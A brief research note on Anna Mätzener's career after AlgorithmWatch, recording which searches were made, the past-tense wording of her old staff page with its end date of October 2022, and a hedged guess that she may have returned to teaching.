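Web and news searches found no later professional or public role for Mätzener, but they did not cover the Swiss commercial register, which would show whether she became a company director. Her old staff page, AlgorithmWatch's *Dr. Anna Mätzener (she/her)*, is still headed "Managing Director", but the text below is in the past tense and gives October 2022 as the end of her time there. She may well have gone on working in a field that leaves few public traces, such as teaching, her previous job.
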